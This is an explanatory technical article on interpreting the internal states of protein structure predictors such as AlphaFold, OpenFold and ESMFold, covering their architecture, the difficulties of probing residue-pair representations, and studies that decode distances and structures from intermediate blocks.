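# Interpreting the internals of protein structure prediction models

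## How structure predictors work and where their internal states can be read

Protein structure prediction models are neural networks that compute the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino-acid sequence. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in CASP14, a 2020 blind assessment in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å at CASP14, against 2.8 Å for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. OpenFold is an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and Meta's ESMFold is a related, faster model that needs only a single sequence. AlphaFold 3 also handles nucleic acids and small molecules, and Boltz-1 is an open model of the same type.

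These networks output a structure without an explanation of how they derived it from the sequence. Interpretability researchers try to find that explanation by recording a network's internal values as it runs, testing what those values encode, and sometimes changing them to see how the predicted structure responds. Feldman and Skolnick (2026) argue in *AlphaInterp* that this work matters in practice because many tools for protein design and related work now build on these predictors, and if a predictor works mainly by matching its input to patterns in its training data, the tools inherit that limit.

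The predictors share a basic design. A deep stack of repeated blocks, called the trunk, refines two internal states. One has a vector for each position in the chain, and the other has a vector for each pair of positions. A final component turns the refined states into coordinates.

### Proteins, contacts and alignments

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds. A residue is an amino acid within a chain, and L is the number of residues. Every residue has the same kind of backbone, which contains a central carbon atom called the alpha carbon (Cα). Each also has a side chain that gives it its particular chemistry. Lysine carries a positive charge, for example, and glutamate a negative one. Researchers usually measure the distance between two residues from one alpha carbon to the other, and commonly count them as in contact when it is below 8 Å.

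Folding brings together residues that lie far apart in the chain. Some local shapes recur in most proteins. In an alpha helix, the backbone winds into a coil, with hydrogen bonds between residues four places apart. A beta strand is a nearly straight stretch that pairs with other strands alongside it. A beta hairpin is two neighbouring strands running in opposite directions and joined by a short loop. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example SWTWENGKWTWK, where each letter stands for one amino acid. The chain doubles back in the middle, at N and G. This puts the tryptophan (W) at position 2 across from the tryptophan at position 11, and the glutamate (E) at position 5 across from the lysine (K) at position 8. Lu and colleagues chose hairpins for their experiments because an isolated helix or strand lacks longer-range interactions, while larger motifs have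 so many overlapping interactions that cause and effect are hard to separate.

Evolution provides evidence about which residues are in contact. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same fold while their sequences drift apart. Suppose a positively charged lysine touches a negatively charged glutamate, and a mutation replaces the lysine with a negative residue. The two residues now repel each other, which may make the protein unstable unless another mutation replaces the glutamate with a positive residue. As such paired changes accumulate, positions in contact tend to vary together. In a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), each row is a related sequence and each column is a position in the protein, so columns that vary together suggest a contact.

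Residues can vary together without touching. Sequences with a recent common ancestor share residues for no structural reason, and if residue i touches k and k touches j, then i and j may vary together too. Predictors before AlphaFold 2 already used these correlations, but Jumper and colleagues judged that those predictors still fell far short of experimental accuracy for most proteins without a close relative of known structure.

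### One protein through ESMFold

ESMFold takes a single protein sequence as input, without an alignment. Any evolutionary information it has comes from ESM-2, a language model that Meta trained to fill in hidden amino acids. The version of ESM-2 used in *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million protein sequences, according to the paper's project page.

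For a 100-residue protein that contains the hairpin above, ESM-2 represents each residue as a vector of 2,560 numbers and revises that vector at each of its 36 layers. In the code that Meta published for the full model, ESMFold takes a learned weighted average of the input embedding and the outputs of all the layers. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final layer has a weight of 0.90. A small network then maps the average to 1,024 numbers per residue, and the code adds a learned vector for the amino-acid type to produce the starting single representation.

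Accounts differ on how the pair representation starts. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) describes ESMFold as using ESM-2's attention maps, which relate pairs of residues and implicitly capture structural constraints. In Meta's code those maps are optional, and without them the pair state starts at zero. Lu and colleagues describe it as starting from learned positional embeddings alone, which is consistent with the setting being off. Meta's trunk code adds these embeddings just before the first block. They depend only on the distance and direction between two residues along the chain, and the code treats all separations beyond 32 alike. The pair of tryptophans at positions 2 and 11 therefore starts with the same vector as any other pair nine places apart. Any chemical information in the pair state later in the first pass must come from the single representation.

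The trunk has 48 blocks. The single representation has shape L × 1024 and the pair representation has shape L × L × 128. In the example, where L = 100, they contain 102,400 and 1,280,000 numbers. Pairs are ordered, so $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$ are separate vectors. Each block adds corrections to both representations, so earlier blocks' contributions persist unless a later block cancels them.

Within a block the single representation changes first, through self-attention: each residue i takes in a weighted mixture of information from all residues j. The weights come from a score with two parts,

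$$A^{h}_{ij} = \frac{Q^{h}_{i}\cdot K^{h}_{j}}{\sqrt{d}} + \beta^{h}_{ij}, \qquad \beta_{ij} = W_{\beta}\, z_{ij}.$$

The fraction is ordinary attention. It measures how well a query vector computed from $s_i$ matches a key vector computed from $s_j$, separately for each attention head h, with d the length of those vectors. The added term is the pair2seq bias, for which a learned linear map reduces the pair vector to one number per head. A softmax turns scores into weights, so a bias of 2 multiplies a residue's weight relative to the others by about 7. If the pair vector for positions 2 and 11 yields a large positive bias, information passes between the two tryptophans even when their queries and keys match poorly. (The default settings in Meta's trunk code imply 32 heads; the project page by Lu and colleagues counts 8.)

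After the attention step and a small feed-forward network, the block updates the pair representation. The seq2pair step builds a vector for each pair out of the two single vectors:

$$\phi_{ij} = \left[\,u_i \odot v_j \;;\; u_i - v_j\,\right], \qquad u_i = W_u s_i, \quad v_j = W_v s_j.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the semicolon concatenates the product and the difference. The block projects the result to the width of the pair state and adds it to $z_{ij}$. The product can express a relation that neither residue has on its own. For example, if an entry of u and v is positive for positively charged residues and negative for negatively charged ones, its product is negative exactly when the two charges are opposite, as with the glutamate at position 5 and the lysine at position 8.

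### The triangle operations

Seq2pair handles two residues at a time, and a table of pairwise relations filled in this way need not describe any possible object. Three points in space obey the triangle inequality,

$$|d_{ik} - d_{jk}| \;\le\; d_{ij} \;\le\; d_{ik} + d_{jk},$$

so if residue 2 lies within 5 Å of some residue k, and k lies within 5 Å of residue 11, then residues 2 and 11 cannot be more than 10 Å apart. Jumper and colleagues give this constraint as their reason for updating each pair from the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. ESMFold's blocks took over the same operations.

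The triangle multiplicative update does this by multiplication and summing. Leaving out normalisation, its "outgoing" form is

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + g_{ij} \odot W \sum_{k} a_{ik} \odot b_{jk},$$

where a and b are learned projections of the pair vectors and $g_{ij}$ is a gate, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales the update. For the pair (i, j), the sum runs over every third residue k and combines what the pair state holds about (i, k) with what it holds about (j, k). Xu, Xu and Li (2023), in *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2*, describe the two versions in terms of the L × L grid: the outgoing update combines rows i and j, and a matching "incoming" update combines columns i and j, with $a_{ki}$ and $b_{kj}$ in the sum.

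Triangle attention replaces the plain sum over k with a weighted one. In the notation of the earlier formulas, and following the definition in Ran, Lowman and colleagues (2026), in *TurboPairFormer*, each head computes

$$o_{ij} = \sum_{k} \mathrm{softmax}_{k}\!\left(\frac{Q_{ij}\cdot K_{ik}}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{jk}\right) V_{ik},$$

and the block adds a projection of $o_{ij}$ to $z_{ij}$. The query comes from the pair to be updated. Keys and values come from the other pairs that start at residue i, and the bias $b_{jk}$ comes from the side that closes the triangle. A second version works with pairs that end at the same residue. All this is expensive: a protein of 100 residues has 10,000 ordered pairs and a million combinations of pair and third residue, and doubling the length multiplies the cost of triangle attention by eight.

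The two operations overlap a good deal. Jumper and colleagues developed the multiplicative update as a replacement for the attention that needed less computation. They found that networks with either one alone reached high accuracy, but kept both because the combination did better. Both operations let the sides of a triangle affect one another, though neither formula computes a distance or enforces the triangle inequality. Experiments that disable the operations are needed to find out how a trained network uses them.

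### Coordinates and recycling

After block 48 (numbered 47 in most papers, which count from zero), ESMFold projects the single state down to 384 numbers per residue, keeps the pair state at 128 numbers per pair, and passes both to the structure module. The module represents each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. In AlphaFold 2's version, all the bodies start at the origin with the same orientation. The module then moves and rotates them in several rounds (eight in Meta's settings for ESMFold). It uses a form of attention that takes account of the residues' current positions and gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. Small networks predict the side-chain angles.

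ESMFold also has output heads that bypass the structure module. One of them applies a linear layer to the final pair state to produce the distogram, a probability distribution over 64 distance bins for each pair of residues. The final pair state is a natural target for study because it is only one linear layer away from the predicted distances.

The whole trunk then runs again, a process called recycling. For each new pass, Meta's code goes back to the starting single and pair states and adds normalised copies of the final states from the previous pass. It also adds to the pair state a learned vector for the distance between the two residues in the structure just predicted, sorted into 15 bins with edges from about 3.4 to 21.4 Å. By default the code makes four passes, or three recycles, but a user who asks for four recycles gets five passes, which matters when comparing papers.

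Recycling complicates experiments on internal states. Each pass produces its own version of a state such as the pair state after block 24, and a change made in an early pass can affect all later ones. Lu and colleagues turned recycling off for this reason, after finding that it improved predictions very little for the short proteins they used. Recycling also complicates gradient methods, because Meta's code tracks gradients only through the last pass.

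### What differs in the other predictors

AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold start from a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). ESMFold has one vector per residue, while these models have an MSA representation with one vector for every residue of every aligned sequence, an N × L grid for N sequences of aligned length L. Each model's trunk has 48 blocks, called Evoformer blocks. Attention runs along the rows of the grid, within one sequence, and down the columns, comparing the sequences at one position. The pair state adds a bias to the row attention, as pair2seq does in ESMFold. The first row represents the protein whose structure is being predicted, and it supplies the single representation for the structure module.

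The counterpart of seq2pair in the Evoformer is the outer product mean. For the pair (i, j) it takes projected vectors from columns i and j, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, averages over the sequences, and maps the average to an update of $z_{ij}$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_{ni} \otimes v_{nj}.$$

The Evoformer's outer product mean is close to the calculation needed to infer contacts from covariation. The average of the products equals the product of the averages when two alignment columns vary independently, and departs from it when they vary together. The Evoformer can therefore pick up covariation directly from the alignment in every block, whereas ESMFold depends on what ESM-2 has stored about related sequences.

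AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 process the alignment earlier, in a short MSA module that writes the result into the pair state. The 48 Pairformer blocks that follow have only a single and a pair state. In AlphaFold 3, these have shapes L × 384 and L × L × 128, where L is the number of tokens. Each standard residue or nucleotide is one token, and so is each heavy atom of anything else.

In Pairformer blocks, the pair state still biases attention in the single state, but there is no seq2pair step. Lu and colleagues, who compared ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, point out that Boltz-1 passes information from sequence to pairs only in the MSA module. Changing the single state partway through the Pairformer therefore cannot affect the pair state in the same pass, whereas in ESMFold the same change reaches the pair state within one block. Lu and colleagues count the MSA module as blocks 0 to 3 of Boltz-1's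 trunk, so block numbers do not correspond exactly across the three models.

AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 also differ in their last component, where a diffusion module replaces the structure module. The diffusion module starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step, guided by the final single and pair states. Different random starts can give different coordinates for the same trunk output, so a study that alters the trunk has to separate the effect of the alteration from this variation.

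Biohub distributes ESMFold2, a successor to ESMFold that can fold proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both worked on the original ESMFold.

### Measures

Studies of internal states often train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property of the protein from recorded activations. When the property is a number, such as a distance, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variation that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no properties, such as whether two residues are in contact, the usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Few residue pairs are in contact, so a probe with a high AUROC may still flag more false contacts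 than true ones.

TM-score measures how similar two whole structures are. It superimposes them and averages how closely their residues coincide, adjusting for the length of the protein. Scores range from 0 to 1, and two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same fold.

The models also output estimates of their own accuracy. pLDDT is a predicted score for each residue, from 0 to 100, of how well the distances to its neighbours will match the true structure, and pTM is a prediction of the model's TM-score. A study that predicts pLDDT from internal states therefore shows something about the model's confidence, and only indirectly about its accuracy. Over 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between pLDDT and the true value, and 0.85 between pTM and the true TM-score. These correlations are for ordinary inputs to an unaltered network and may not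 hold once an experimenter has changed its activations.

### Hook points

A hook point is a place in the computation where researchers record or change activations. The choice of hook points limits what a study can show. Feldman and Skolnick recorded AlphaFold 3 at four points: before the MSA module, after it, and after the Pairformer in the first and last of ten passes. They note that even the earliest state contains some evolutionary information, because the input includes the frequency of each amino acid at each position of the alignment. Recordings at these points can show what the Pairformer as a whole adds, but not which block makes a particular change. Liu and colleagues sampled five of ESMFold's 48 blocks, and Lu and colleagues intervened at every block.

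| Hook point | Shape | Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers (ESM-2) | L × 2560 at each of 36 layers, plus the input embedding | ESMFold |
| MSA representation after each Evoformer block | N × L vectors | AlphaFold 2, OpenFold |
| MSA module output (pair state) | L × L × 128 | AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 |
| Single state after each block | L × 1024 in ESMFold; L × 384 in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1; first row of the MSA representation in AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold | All |
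| Pair state after each block | L × L × 128 | All |
| Seq2pair update | L × L × 128 | ESMFold in every block; AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold in every block, as the outer product mean; AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 in the MSA module only |
| Pair2seq bias | L × L × number of heads | All |
| Input to the distogram head | L × L × 128 | All |
| Input to the structure module | L × 384 and L × L × 128 | ESMFold, AlphaFold 2, OpenFold |
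| Recycling step | The previous pass's single and pair states; also L × L binned distances from the predicted structure in ESMFold, AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold | All |
| Diffusion module | L × 384 and L × L × 128 as guidance; three coordinates per atom at each denoising step | AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 |

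## Why residue-pair states are hard for methods built on language models

Most methods for studying a network's internal states come from research on language models, which have one vector per token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. Researchers can usually store the vectors they need, translate any of them into likely next words, swap them between two sentences of equal length, average them over a text, and treat a large set of tokens as a large sample. Much of this also works on ESMFold's single representation, which has one vector per position. But the pair representation has one vector for each pair of residues, so researchers have to rethink each of these steps.

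### Size

For a protein of 300 residues, ESMFold's single state after each block has 300 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 307,200 numbers in total. The pair state has 300 × 300 = 90,000 vectors of 128 numbers, or 11.5 million in total. Over the 48 blocks in one pass through the trunk, the single state adds up to about 15 million numbers and the pair state to 553 million. The default four passes bring the pair total to 2.2 billion. For a protein of L residues, the pair state is L/8 times as large as the single state.

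At four bytes per number, one pass on a 300-residue protein produces 2.2 GB of pair states and 59 MB of single states. This is manageable for a few hundred proteins. *Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) stored the pair state after each of OpenFold's 48 blocks, with recycling off, in a study of 552 proteins. If all of them had 300 residues, their pair states would take up about 1.2 TB.

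It takes far more data to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Liu and colleagues trained their single-state dictionaries on 95 million vectors from 500,000 protein sequences, which implies an average of 190 residues per sequence. The same sequences would give at least 18 billion pair vectors per block, or about 9 TB. For the pair state, they instead used 4.8 million vectors from 967 proteins. The pair dictionaries were therefore trained on about 500 times fewer proteins and could easily lack a relation found only in rare folds. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate set of features for every pair by summarising each residue's row and column of the pair state.

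Memory also limits probes, so Feldman and Skolnick drew at most 3,000 pairs from each protein. A 300-residue protein has 44,850 pairs if order is ignored, so each pair had about a one in fifteen chance of being included. Uniform sampling also yields mostly pairs that are far apart in space. A residue has room for only a limited number of neighbours, so the number of contacts grows roughly in proportion to the protein's length L, while the number of pairs grows with L². In longer proteins, contacts therefore make up a smaller share of a random sample, and a probe's average error reflects distant pairs more.

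### No vocabulary to read out

A language model's final step multiplies its last vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. It requires no training, and it can return any token in the vocabulary, including one the researcher did not think to look for.

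Structure predictors have no vocabulary. The nearest thing to a vocabulary matrix is the distogram head. Feldman and Skolnick give AlphaFold 3's version, which in the notation used here is

$$\ell_{ij} = W z_{ij} + W z_{ji} + 2b,$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ holds the scores for the 64 distance bins, W is a learned matrix and b a learned offset. Nothing prevents a researcher from applying this head to the pair state after block 10, but the head was trained only on the final state, and early blocks may represent distance along other directions. The logit lens has this weakness too. The distogram head has the further limitation that its bins can express only distances. Lu and colleagues found that early blocks write information about electric charge into the pair state, and a distance read-out would not reveal it.

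The predicted structure is even harder to read from an intermediate state. A language model can compute the next-token scores at a position from one vector, but the structure module uses all the pair vectors and the single state together, so no individual vector can be decoded into a structure.

Researchers therefore train a substitute, such as a structure module fitted to each block or a distance probe. Khire and colleagues trained distance probes at every block to predict the distances in OpenFold's own final structure. Because the target is the same for every block, a change in the score from one block to the next reflects a change in the pair state. Unlike the logit lens, however, a trained probe may pick out a direction that the later blocks don't use.

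Each probe also uses only one pair's vector at a time. Khire and colleagues acknowledge that information about a pair may be spread over the vectors of other pairs, in which case their scores understate what the whole state contains. Results from AlphaFold 3 provide some evidence for this. When Feldman and Skolnick gave a distance probe the averages of row i and column j as well as the pair's own vector, R² at the last checkpoint rose from 0.474 to 0.504. They added the pair's separation along the chain at the same time, so the averages may account for only part of this small gain.

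### Lining up donor and target

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a network (the target) with activations recorded from another (the donor) to see whether the output changes accordingly. Language-model researchers can write two sentences that differ by one word and swap the vectors at that word. But two natural proteins usually differ in length, and residue 40 of one has no particular relation to residue 40 of the other.

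Mutated versions of one protein are the closest equivalent to the matched sentences, because substitutions leave the length unchanged. To compare different proteins, a researcher has to choose which residues correspond. Feldman and Skolnick matched residues by number alone in their transplant experiment, overwriting the first rows and columns of the target's pair state with the donor's, up to the length of the shorter protein. That may be adequate for testing whether the donor's confidence carries over, but it cannot show that a particular piece of structure has moved to a corresponding place. In a separate comparison of proteins with similar folds, they used published structural alignments to select K matching residues from each protein, then compared the two K × K blocks of pair vectors. This gives a meaningful correspondence, but only where an alignment exists, and 560 of their 950 protein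 pairs had complete annotations.

Lu and colleagues transplanted local motifs such as hairpins, so they could align donor and target over windows of 15 to 20 residues. A window in the single state is simply a run of vectors. In the pair state there are two reasonable ways to define it:

- The inner block contains the pairs with both residues in the window. For a 20-residue window it has 400 vectors.
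- The full rows and columns contain every pair with at least one residue in the window. In a 300-residue protein that comes to 300² − 280² = 11,600 vectors.

Replacing only the inner block creates a conflict, because the pairs inside the window now describe the donor's hairpin while the pairs that connect the window to the rest of the protein still describe the target's helices. The network's later blocks can resolve this conflict if enough of them remain. Lu and colleagues found that patches to full rows and columns kept working in ESMFold's last blocks, where inner-block patches fail, and they attribute the difference to the time the network needs to spread the change outwards. This is plausible, but the larger patch also replaces 29 times as many vectors in the example above, which might be enough to make it more effective.

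The larger patch also brings in information from outside the motif. The donor vector for a pair with one residue in the hairpin and the other ten places after the hairpin describes a relation to the donor's flanking sequence. The target has a different residue there, or its sequence may have ended before that point. If the output changes, the cause may be the hairpin or the information imported from the donor's flanking sequence.

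### Averages and protein length

Some questions concern a whole protein, such as how confident the model is in its prediction. A regression across proteins needs inputs of a fixed size, and pair states come in a different size for every length. Feldman and Skolnick average over all pairs with i < j:

$$\bar z = \frac{2}{L(L-1)}\sum_{i<j} z_{ij}.$$

The average of the pair vectors has 128 numbers whatever the protein's length, but it still depends on length because longer proteins have a different mix of pairs. Suppose each pair vector encoded only the separation of its two residues along the chain, with all separations beyond 32 treated alike, as in ESMFold's positional embeddings. In a protein of 100 residues, 54% of pairs are within 32 places of each other, compared with 20% at 300 residues and 10% at 600. One could therefore infer the protein's length from the average, even though no vector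 contained anything about its fold.

The AlphaFold 3 data show an effect of this kind. Feldman and Skolnick computed the first principal component of the pooled pair states, the direction along which they vary most across proteins. At the earliest checkpoint, its correlation with sequence length was r = −0.917. By the last checkpoint, this had weakened to −0.77, and the component had also become correlated with the model's confidence score, pTM (Spearman ρ = −0.71). They interpret this as a reorganisation around structural confidence. But length still accounts for about 59% of the component's variance at the last checkpoint, so a probe that predicts pTM from the pooled state could be relying partly on length. Comparing the probe with a baseline given only the length would show how much.

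The method of averaging can also change which features score higher in a comparison. Liu and colleagues pooled features from ESMFold's trunk and from ESM-2, then tested which set was better at retrieving proteins of the same enzyme class or fold. The trunk scored 0.024 to 0.084 lower on every task when they standardised each feature before pooling, but 0.047 to 0.082 higher when they recorded only which features were active. They drew no conclusion from the test. The test used per-residue features, but Liu and colleagues point out that pooling also discards the pairwise relations that distinguish the trunk from the language model.

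### Pairs as a statistical sample

The 44,850 distances between alpha carbons in a 300-residue protein are heavily redundant, because 894 numbers determine them all (three coordinates per residue, minus six for the position and orientation of the whole protein). Consecutive alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart, so by the triangle inequality the distance from residue i to residue j differs from the distance from i to j + 1 by at most 3.8 Å. If a researcher assigns pairs to training and test sets at random, nearly every test pair has a near-duplicate in the training set.

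Splitting by protein addresses this problem by keeping all the pairs from one protein on the same side of the split. Feldman and Skolnick do this, and no two proteins in their main dataset share 30% or more sequence similarity, which limits leakage between related proteins. Liu and colleagues found that individual features appeared to predict how mutations change a protein's stability, but the AUROC fell to 0.55, close to chance, once they grouped the data by protein.

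Error bars should also reflect the number of proteins rather than the number of pairs. Feldman and Skolnick's test set contains up to 240,000 pairs, but they come from only 80 proteins, and the number of proteins is a better guide to how well a result will generalise. Liu and colleagues compute confidence intervals by resampling whole proteins. For their probes of pairwise relations, they also take 220 pairs from each protein. Without such a limit, a protein of 600 residues would count 36 times as much as one of 100.

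Separation along the chain is another confound. Residues two positions apart in the chain are at most about 7.6 Å apart in space, so the usual 8 Å cutoff counts every such pair as a contact regardless of the fold. A probe can identify these contacts from the positional embedding alone. One check is a baseline that receives only the separation |i − j|. Liu and colleagues' baseline reached an R² of just 0.03 on distances, but it probably understates what separation can predict, because it was a linear fit and distance rises steeply over the first few separations before levelling off.

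Khire and colleagues fitted separate linear probes in six ranges of sequence separation, which lets the weights differ between ranges. To remove the advantage a probe gets from separation, a study must also score it within each range. Liu and colleagues controlled for distance in a similar way when they tested whether paired beta strands run in the same or opposite directions. They compared pairs at matched distances, where the two classes differed by only 0.05 Å on average and distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.511.

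Shuffling features or labels shows how high a probe can score by chance. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the trunk features across examples and added them to a probe, its AUROC changed by no more than 0.010. Shuffling labels without restriction also breaks the link between separation and distance, so a probe can beat this baseline by learning only separation. Shuffling labels within separation bins is a stricter test.

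Finally, the pair state has two vectors, $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$, for each distance. Treating them as separate examples counts each distance twice, and keeping only one discards half the state. Khire and colleagues join them into one input of 256 numbers. The choice also matters for interventions, because AlphaFold 3's distogram head adds the scores from the two vectors. Adding a vector to $z_{ij}$ and subtracting it from $z_{ji}$ therefore leaves the distogram unchanged. Lu and colleagues apply their distance steering to both vectors for each pair.

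### A predictor without a pair state

Comparison with SimpleFold, a predictor from Apple, can help show how many of these problems come from the pair representation itself. Wang, Lu and colleagues (*SimpleFold*, 2025) built it from standard transformer blocks, with no alignment, pair representation or triangle operations, and report that its largest version is competitive with established predictors. It takes residue embeddings from a frozen copy of ESM-2 and starts from random atom positions $x_0$. At each time $t$ between 0 and 1, the network predicts a velocity $v$ for every atom, and the sampler moves the atoms accordingly and adds some noise, until they form a structure at $t = 1$. Most of the computation happens in a trunk with one vector per residue.

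The size of this trunk state grows with L instead of L². Using it doesn't require sampling pairs, choosing between an inner block and full rows and columns, or handling a second vector for the reverse direction. An average over residues doesn't shift with the mix of separations, though it may still encode length in other ways.

Other difficulties remain. Donor and target proteins still differ in length. There is still no vocabulary, although the velocity gives an estimate of the finished structure at any time step,

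$$\hat{x} = x_t + (1-t)\,v,$$

which Wang and colleagues use in training. This shows how the prediction develops from step to step. To see how it develops from block to block within a step, a researcher would have to pass intermediate states to an atom decoder trained only on the trunk's final output, or train a new one.

Questions about pairs also remain. A probe for contacts would have to combine the vectors of two residues, and its examples would be as dependent on one another as before. Within the trunk, residues exchange information through attention, and each head's attention weights form an L × L grid.

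SimpleFold also has complications that ESMFold does not. Its trunk runs at every time step, so 300 steps on a 300-residue protein would produce 90,000 residue vectors per block, as many as ESMFold has pair vectors in one pass. As in AlphaFold 3, different random starts can lead to different structures. The architecture does not guarantee that the blocks treat rotated copies of a structure identically, so Wang and colleagues use randomly rotated training examples to teach the network this symmetry. The same partial structure may therefore produce different activations in different orientations. Lu and colleagues leave open whether a model of this kind goes through the same stages as the three they studied.

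## Decoding distances and structures from intermediate layers

AlphaFold 2's structure module converts the trunk's final states into coordinates. Researchers can find out what an earlier block's states contain by training a separate decoder on them, leaving the network unchanged. The decoder can be as large as a second structure module or as small as a weighted sum of 128 numbers. A large decoder may recover more, but it may also do some of the folding itself.

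### A structure module for every block

Jumper and colleagues used large decoders in the AlphaFold 2 paper. They froze the trained network and fitted a separate structure module to each of the 48 Evoformer blocks. The trunk runs four times with recycling, so each protein yields 4 × 48 = 192 intermediate structures. They scored these against the experimental structure with GDT, which measures how many residues lie close to their true positions once the structures are superimposed.

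After the first few blocks, the structures improved a little at each block until they stopped improving. How soon they stopped depended on the protein. LmrP has 408 residues in two domains, which are parts of a chain that fold into separate compact units. Both domains had the correct structure within the first few blocks, although their packing against each other took longer to settle. ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, needed nearly the full depth of the network, and its helices and strands rearranged over many blocks before reaching the final structure. ORF8 has only 106 residues, so length does not explain the difference.

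Jumper and colleagues also made videos of two larger proteins. In the first, which has 863 residues, the domains formed early and their packing changed later, as in LmrP. In the second, a viral RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues, some domains formed quickly and others took much longer. The four proteins vary in size and difficulty, but they are too few to show how common each pattern is.

A correct structure decoded from block 5 shows that the state contains enough information for a strong decoder to find the fold. It doesn't show that the trunk already represents the fold in a form that later blocks use. The structure module is a substantial network with its own attention, and it uses all the pair vectors at once, so when it is trained on block 5, it can learn to do some of the computation that blocks 6 to 48 would otherwise do. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than that of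 Jumper and colleagues, who interpret each intermediate structure as the network's belief about the most likely structure at that block. The contrast between LmrP and ORF8 is more robust, because both proteins went through the same decoders.

Because of recycling, only the first 48 of the 192 structures show a prediction developing from the sequence and alignment. The rest show how the trunk revises an earlier prediction, since each recycling pass starts with information from the previous one.

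### Distances in OpenFold, block by block

Khire and colleagues used much smaller decoders on OpenFold. They tested how well the two vectors for a pair of residues, $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$, predict the distance between those residues in OpenFold's final structure. Their 552 proteins came from CAMEO, a running benchmark of newly released structures, and ECOD, a database that classifies protein domains by ancestry. They fitted four kinds of probe at every block:

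- A shared linear probe has one set of weights for all proteins.
- A gated linear probe has separate weights for six ranges of separation along the chain: 1, 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–49, and 50 or more residues.
- XGBoost adds up the outputs of 700 small decision trees, so it can capture relations that are not linear.
- A per-protein linear probe has separate weights for each protein.

They tested the shared, gated and XGBoost probes with five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data by protein so that no test protein was used in training. The per-protein probe can only be tested on held-out pairs from the protein it was fitted to, so its scores are a poor guide to how well the result generalises to other proteins.

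After the first block, numbered 0, the shared linear probe had an R² of 0.50. This rose to 0.83 by block 18, stayed almost level at 0.84 until block 33, and reached 0.93 at block 47. If the distances in a protein had a standard deviation of 10 Å, the typical error would be about 7 Å after the first block, 4 Å between blocks 18 and 33, and 2.6 Å at block 47. The per-protein and XGBoost probes followed the same pattern, with the changes at about the same blocks.

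OpenFold's first block already includes an outer product mean and the triangle operations, so its output can contain covariation from the alignment as well as the residues' separation along the chain. This could explain why the starting value is as high as 0.50. A baseline given only the separation would show how much of the 0.50 comes from covariation.

Accuracy also changed during the plateau. Khire and colleagues grouped pairs by their distance in the final structure and measured the average error in ångströms for each group. From about block 1 to block 20, the error fell in every group. Between blocks 20 and 30, it rose for pairs 5 to 10 Å apart with all four probes, and for pairs closer than 5 Å with three of them. It then fell again in every group until the end of the trunk. Most pairs in a protein are far apart, so a loss of accuracy among close pairs has little effect on the overall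 R², but close pairs determine the contacts. For several blocks in the middle of the trunk, a pair's own vectors therefore predicted local geometry less accurately. The decoded distances also violated the triangle inequality more in some of these blocks. Khire and colleagues compare this with the effects of switching off parts of the trunk.

The late rise has at least two possible explanations. The last blocks may compute distances that the middle blocks did not contain, or they may put existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. Training encourages the second outcome, because the distogram head applies a linear map to the final pair state. However, XGBoost scores also rose in the last blocks, even though XGBoost depends less on a linear format. This suggests that reformatting is not the whole explanation, although some formats can also be easier than others for decision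 trees to use.

### Turning distances into coordinates

A table of decoded distances is not yet a structure. Khire and colleagues converted each table into coordinates with multidimensional scaling, a standard method that works in closed form when the distances are exact. Let $x_i$ be the position of residue i, with the origin at the centre of the protein. The squared distance between two residues is

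$$d_{ij}^2 = |x_i|^2 + |x_j|^2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j .$$

Subtracting the average of each row and each column from the table of squared distances, and adding back the overall average, removes the first two terms. Multiplying by −½ then leaves only the dot products. In matrix form,

$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,J D^{(2)} J, \qquad B_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j,$$

where $D^{(2)}$ holds the squared distances and J is the matrix that subtracts the averages. For a real object in three dimensions, B has at most three nonzero eigenvalues, all of them positive. The matching eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the three coordinates of every residue.

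Decoded distances contain errors, so B has more than three nonzero eigenvalues, some of which may be negative. The method keeps only the three largest. As Khire and colleagues point out, it therefore returns a set of points even when no real object could have the decoded distances. As checks, they report at each block how much of the sum of the positive eigenvalues comes from the top three and how much the distances in the reconstruction differ from the decoded ones.

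The reconstructions had average TM-scores above 0.4 in the earliest blocks, above 0.5 by block 9 and above 0.7 by block 18. Like R², the scores then levelled off and rose again near the end. They measure similarity to OpenFold's own final structure, so a score above 0.5 at block 9 means that the overall fold of the eventual prediction can already be decoded from separate pair vectors. LmrP fits this average over hundreds of proteins well, but some proteins, such as ORF8, settle much later.

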